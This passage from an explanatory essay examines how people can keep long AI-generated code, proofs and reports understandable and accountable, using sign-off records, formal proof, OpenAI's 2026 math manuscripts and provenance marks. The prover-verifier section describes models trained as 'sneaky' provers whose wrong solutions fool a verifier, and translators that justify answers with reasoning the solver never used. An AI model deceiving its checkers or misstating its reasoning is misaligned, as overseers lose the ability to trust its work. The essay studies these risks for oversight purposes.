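Surveillance can also make the record less informative, because people may censor themselves, as Shavit and colleagues warn. If the engineer knows that her manager can read her sessions, she may decide not to type "I don't understand this function", although that message would tell her colleague more about what she understood than anything else in the file. Or she may ask the question on her phone, so that it is missing from the company's record of the session.

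Limits on access and storage could reduce this risk. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting who can open incident records and setting different retention periods for routine conversations and evidence that a regulator might need. The engineer's company could keep the sessions behind merged code for several years, let colleagues open them only to investigate a fault, and delete everything else after a month. Eight months later, her colleague would still have the session about the retry code, but not her request for help with a difficult email to her manager.

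## What can keep an artifact legible when nobody can read all of it?

A saved session could show the engineer's colleague why the model proposed a queue, but it wouldn't make the 4,000 lines quicker to read. Engineers, mathematicians and auditors have found several ways to keep some understanding of work that is too long or too difficult for one person to follow.

| Measure | Question it mainly helps answer | Main cost |
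|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | What did the artifact contain? | More reviews, and more ways for changes to interact |
| Reviewing a specification | What did the artifact contain? | Writing it precisely and keeping it current |
| Formal proof | What did the artifact contain? | Expert work on what exactly to prove |
| Links to sources | What did the artifact contain? | Somebody has to follow them |
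| Provenance marks | Who acted? | Little time, but people leave them out |
| Recording a view before seeing the advice | For what reasons did they act? | Slower decisions |
| Explaining the artifact before approval | For what reasons did they act? | The signer's time |
| Sampled audits of the whole system | What did the artifact contain? | Staff time, and rare problems slip through |

None of these measures focuses mainly on recording which actions a person took, because ordinary logs already do that fairly well. There is little evidence for several of them. Many of the software suggestions come from writers whose work Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, and those writers mostly don't measure whether the practices they recommend work.

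### Smaller pieces and written intentions

One of those writers never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. By the Cisco figures, a sitting of 60 to 90 minutes covers 400 to 600 lines. Under that rule, the engineer would have split the retry code into seven to ten pieces, and she could later have undone one without losing the rest.

Splitting an artifact works only if each piece makes sense by itself, and half a queue does not. The pieces can also interact, as the March and June changes did, so customers could still pay twice even if each piece passed review.

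The engineer could instead review a specification, which describes what the code has to do and is usually much shorter than the code. Two pages could cover how long to wait for the bank, how often to retry and what must never happen. Lyu and colleagues found that some teams building AI agents now store their instructions to the model with the code, and test and version the two together. An outsider can then find the instructions that went with any past version of the code.

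But if the engineer writes "retry failed payments" without defining when a payment has failed, the model has to choose how long to wait before treating it as failed, and someone who reviews only the specification won't see that choice. Documents also go out of date. Jenkins and colleagues note that this was a common problem in software before AI and that it gets worse when the documents also have to serve as legal evidence.

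Somebody must also check that the code does what the specification requires. Tests can do part of this, but Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described teams that judged an agent's work by existing tests just because they were there, even if they were outdated or incomplete. Some teams therefore decide how to check the work before assigning it to a model, and 75% of survey responses rated this practice effective.

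### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof can cover the cases that tests miss. The best-known example of a proof too long for its reviewers is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998. The conjecture, which Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the same share as a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Hales's proof consisted of roughly 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

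*Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After several years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof anyway. Hales wasn't satisfied, and in 2003 he started a project to rewrite the whole argument so that a computer could check every step. He and his collaborators finished in 2014.

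They used programs called proof assistants, which accept a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. One of these, HOL Light, checks every step with a core of a few hundred lines of code. A sceptic can study that core instead of the enormous proof.

The sceptic still has to read what the computer proved. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017), Hales and his colleagues give the statement, which fits in a few lines. It concerns any set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres with a radius of 1. For every such set there is a constant *c* such that, for any *r* of at least 1, a ball of radius *r* around a fixed point contains at most this many of the points:

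πr³/√18 + cr²

The first term is about 0.74*r*³. A ball of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one small sphere, so the term corresponds to filling 74% of the ball. The second term allows for spheres near the edge.

If someone had typed 3 instead of 2 as the minimum distance, the spheres would never touch and far fewer would fit. A few lines of school geometry show that the number would be at most about 0.30*r*³, plus an allowance for the edge. The computer would have accepted this easy proof, but the result would not have applied to stacked oranges, which touch. Only a person who knew what Kepler meant could have spotted the mistake, and only by reading the definition of a packing as well as the theorem.

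### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face this division of work on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

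A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but worried about the majority that no computer had checked.

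People have to read the rest, and there aren't enough readers. The summaries alone run to about 40 pages. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof.

Even a complete Lean proof leaves several things for people to judge. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", so a reader has to check that there are none. OpenAI's ten earlier results, from August, had no such gaps, according to Quartz (2026). But mvidmar, a newsletter writer, points out that a proof checker doesn't establish whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians thought was open, or whether the argument is original. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, claims that one of the August proofs reused an argument from a 2016 paper of his without citing it. His claim has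 not been established, but he noticed the apparent reuse by reading, and a proof checker couldn't have detected it.

The written paper and the checked proof can also differ. In September, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow, along with a computer-checked proof written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If so, people have been trying to read a different proof from the one the computer checked.

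Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true. Those who spoke to NPR in September believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A certificate can make it safe to rely on an artifact that nobody understands, but it doesn't help anyone explain the artifact.

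### Proving the right thing about a payment

The retry code would raise the same difficulty. Suppose the engineer asks for a proof that the code never sends the bank a second request after the bank has confirmed the first. A checker could confirm this for every possible sequence of events. The proof would be valid but wouldn't rule out double charges, even though it sounds as if it would. If the bank takes 20 seconds to reply and the code stops waiting after ten, the code sends the second request before any confirmation arrives, and the customer pays twice.

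She should have asked for a proof that the bank completes at most one charge per order. Nobody can prove this from the retry code alone, because it also depends on what the bank does with a repeated request. The proof would need an explicit assumption, such as "the bank rejects a second request with the same label". Her colleague could then call the bank and ask whether that is true, which is far easier than reading 4,000 lines.

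Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that developing and verifying roughly 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system called seL4 had taken about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Models that write proofs should greatly reduce this work. They can also draft the statement to be proved, but somebody has to check it as carefully as a lawyer checks a definition in a contract.

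### Training models to write checkable answers

Most documents have no formal version, so researchers have also tried training models to write text that readers can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to school-level mathematics problems. Its solutions became long and strange, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

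The researchers then trained a large "prover" to write solutions and a much smaller "verifier" to judge them. In some runs they told the prover to be helpful and rewarded correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In others they told it to be sneaky and rewarded wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, although nobody had trained the models on human judgments of them.

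This lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second "translator" model rewrite the solution so that a weaker model could check it. In their tests, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the 2024 way got 22.3%. The solutions became shorter and better organised in translation, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

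The translator has a weakness when used for keeping records. It has to keep the solver's answer but not the solver's reasoning, so it could justify the answer with an argument the solver never used. The loan officer did much the same by looking through the file for a reason after refusing the decorator. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged this limit, defining "legibility" as how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model reached it.

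*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers still define "legibility" inconsistently, and that each line of a solution can follow from the last while the solution skips a step that only a strong model could fill in. No one in this field has shown that a person can check a 4,000-line program this way. The Navier–Stokes paper suggests that by late 2026 the strongest models still weren't writing for readers, even when the readers were professional mathematicians.

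### Tracing a sentence to its source

With a report or a clinical note, people often need to know where a statement came from more than whether it follows logically. Software can link each sentence to the passage it is based on. The resident who doubted that "most respondents" supported higher parking charges could click on the sentence and see the responses the chatbot had counted. If the council officer had uploaded only 200 of the 300 responses, the other 100 would be missing from the list.

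A link can lead to a passage that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that about a quarter of the citations did not fully support their sentences. Newer systems may do better, but readers have to follow some of the links to find out. Links also don't reveal omissions, such as the diagnosis missing from some scribe notes, because an omission has no sentence to carry a link.

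Provenance marks, such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag, show where a text came from. Outsiders have only part of this information for the mathematics manuscripts. An independent advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and summaries of some of the reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

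As a result, mathematicians can't tell who chose the questions. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. The company promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so readers can at least see what changed and when.

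Adding a mark takes a minute if the tool does it automatically. But the mark isn't evidence that anyone read the passage, and if nearly everything in a project has the same mark, readers will soon stop noticing it.

### What the signer thought, before and after

An outsider can see how far advice changed someone's mind only if that person wrote down a view before seeing the advice. If the loan officer recorded "approve, steady income" and then refused the loan after seeing the model's recommendation, an auditor would know that the model had probably changed her decision, whatever she wrote in the letter. Some of Tavantzis and colleagues' writers recommend sketching a solution before asking a model for one. If the engineer had first written "a timer, as in the old code", her colleague would know that the queue wasn't her idea.

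This can improve the decision too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, including one where they had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. An organisation introducing such a step would probably hear complaints, and some staff would type the first thing that came to mind to get past it.

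After seeing the artifact, the signer can try to explain it, which will probably reveal gaps in their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Similarly, the engineer may believe she understands the retry code until she tries to explain it.

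Some software teams approve a change only if a developer can explain it. One writer wants developers to explain how a change normally works, how it can fail and why they chose that approach. Another describes a coding agent that quizzes developers about the code and blocks them from saving it until they can explain it. A third lists payments among the areas where people should keep especially close control.

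The obvious way to cheat is to have the model write the explanation. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a system that takes an action may also produce the explanation and checks that justify it. The engineer could paste in three fluent paragraphs without reading them, and the record would look better than "Rework payment retry logic" but contain no more of her own reasons.

A prediction is harder to fake. Her reviewer could ask what happens if the bank takes 20 seconds to reply, have her answer on the spot, then run the code with a simulated slow bank. If she is wrong, they both find out before any customer is affected. This also tests whether she can apply an explanation to a new case, which Hills considered part of understanding. The test might take half an hour for a change of this size, so a team would have to reserve it for code that can do serious damage.

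### Checking a sample

These measures apply to one artifact at a time, so they do little to keep the whole collection legible. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a writer who suggests an audit every three months. The team identifies the files that change most often, notes which AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one.

A random sample shows how common a problem is but often misses rare ones. If nobody can explain 20 of the year's 200 changes, an auditor who picks 20 changes at random has an 89% chance of including at least one that nobody can explain. If nobody can explain just two, the chance falls to 19%.

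To test how the parts work together, the auditor can pick a few real payments instead of a few changes and ask an engineer to trace each one from the customer's click to the money leaving the account. Some should be unusual cases, such as the slowest payments of the month, because a random sample would rarely include them. The METR researchers followed individual items in much the same way when they checked 100 messages.

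### What record-keeping does to people

All of this produces more records, and people change their behaviour when somebody records it. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had tried to evade or resist record-keeping. One reported that colleagues had altered large amounts of data before an audit to meet their targets and changed it back afterwards. Such a record would be worse than none, because an auditor would rely on it.

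Chappidi and colleagues compare these tactics to "everyday resistance", a term from James C. Scott, who also described the French peasants and their few windows. In a more recent example, when companies began tracking office attendance by counting badge taps, some staff tapped in, had a coffee and left. Similarly, a company that requires engineers to scroll through every line before approving a change can expect some of them to scroll quickly without reading.

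But 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the change positive. Some said staff had become more careful or had started to take documentation seriously. The survey measured opinions, mostly from people with five years' experience or less, so it doesn't show whether the records improved. It does suggest that resistance is common enough to plan for.

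The survey also touched on surveillance. Sixteen respondents said their organisation had to record information it would rather not hold, and only 18 were worried about someone reusing the data for another purpose. A candid sign-off needs the same protection as a saved session. Jenkins and colleagues suggest "selective disclosure", showing each reader only the part of a record they need. If the engineer admits that she doesn't understand part of the code, the colleague investigating double charges needs to see that, but the manager setting her pay doesn't.

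### A sign-off record for the 4,000-line merge

A useful sign-off therefore has to be short enough for people to complete honestly. Shi and DiFranzo trace an agent's action through seven stages, from the permission to act through to ways of repairing and challenging the result. The last two are easy to forget, and they are useful here as well. For the retry code, the engineer's record might look like this:

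| Field | The engineer's entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The company's coding model wrote all the code. I reviewed part of it and approved the release. The session and the model's version are saved with this merge. | Who acted? |
| Review | I read about 900 of the 4,000 lines: everything that contacts the bank or decides that a payment has failed. I did not read the rest. | What act did they perform? |
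| Instructions | Retry failed card payments up to three times. Keep waiting retries if the server restarts. Never charge an order twice. | What did the artifact contain? |
| Checks | The automated tests pass. I restarted the server with 50 retries waiting and lost none. | What did the artifact contain? |
| My view beforehand | A timer, as in the old code. | For what reasons did they act? |
| Reason for the design | The model suggested a queue because it survives a restart. A timer could do that too if it saved its state, but that looked more complicated. | For what reasons did they act? |
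| Reason for releasing now | The old code is losing payments every day. | For what reasons did they act? |
| Untested prediction | If the bank replies after our ten-second wait, I expect it to reject the second request as a duplicate. | What did the artifact contain? |
| Undoing it | Switch back to the old code, then clear the queue by hand. | What did the artifact contain? |
| Questions and complaints | Ask me or the payments team. Customers can dispute a charge with their order number. | Who acted? |

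At 400 lines an hour, reading 900 lines takes two and a quarter hours, and the form might take another 20 minutes. The total is about a quarter of the time she would need to read everything. Choosing the right 900 lines is the hard part, and she could get it wrong.

Eight months later, her colleague would probably start with the untested prediction. He could simulate a slow bank that afternoon and see the customer pay twice. Writing the prediction down might also have prompted her to run the test herself before the release.

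He would still be relying on her honesty about the 900 lines, though he could partly check that against the times in the saved session. He couldn't check the line about the untested prediction that way. Engineers will keep writing lines like it only if they don't get into trouble for them.
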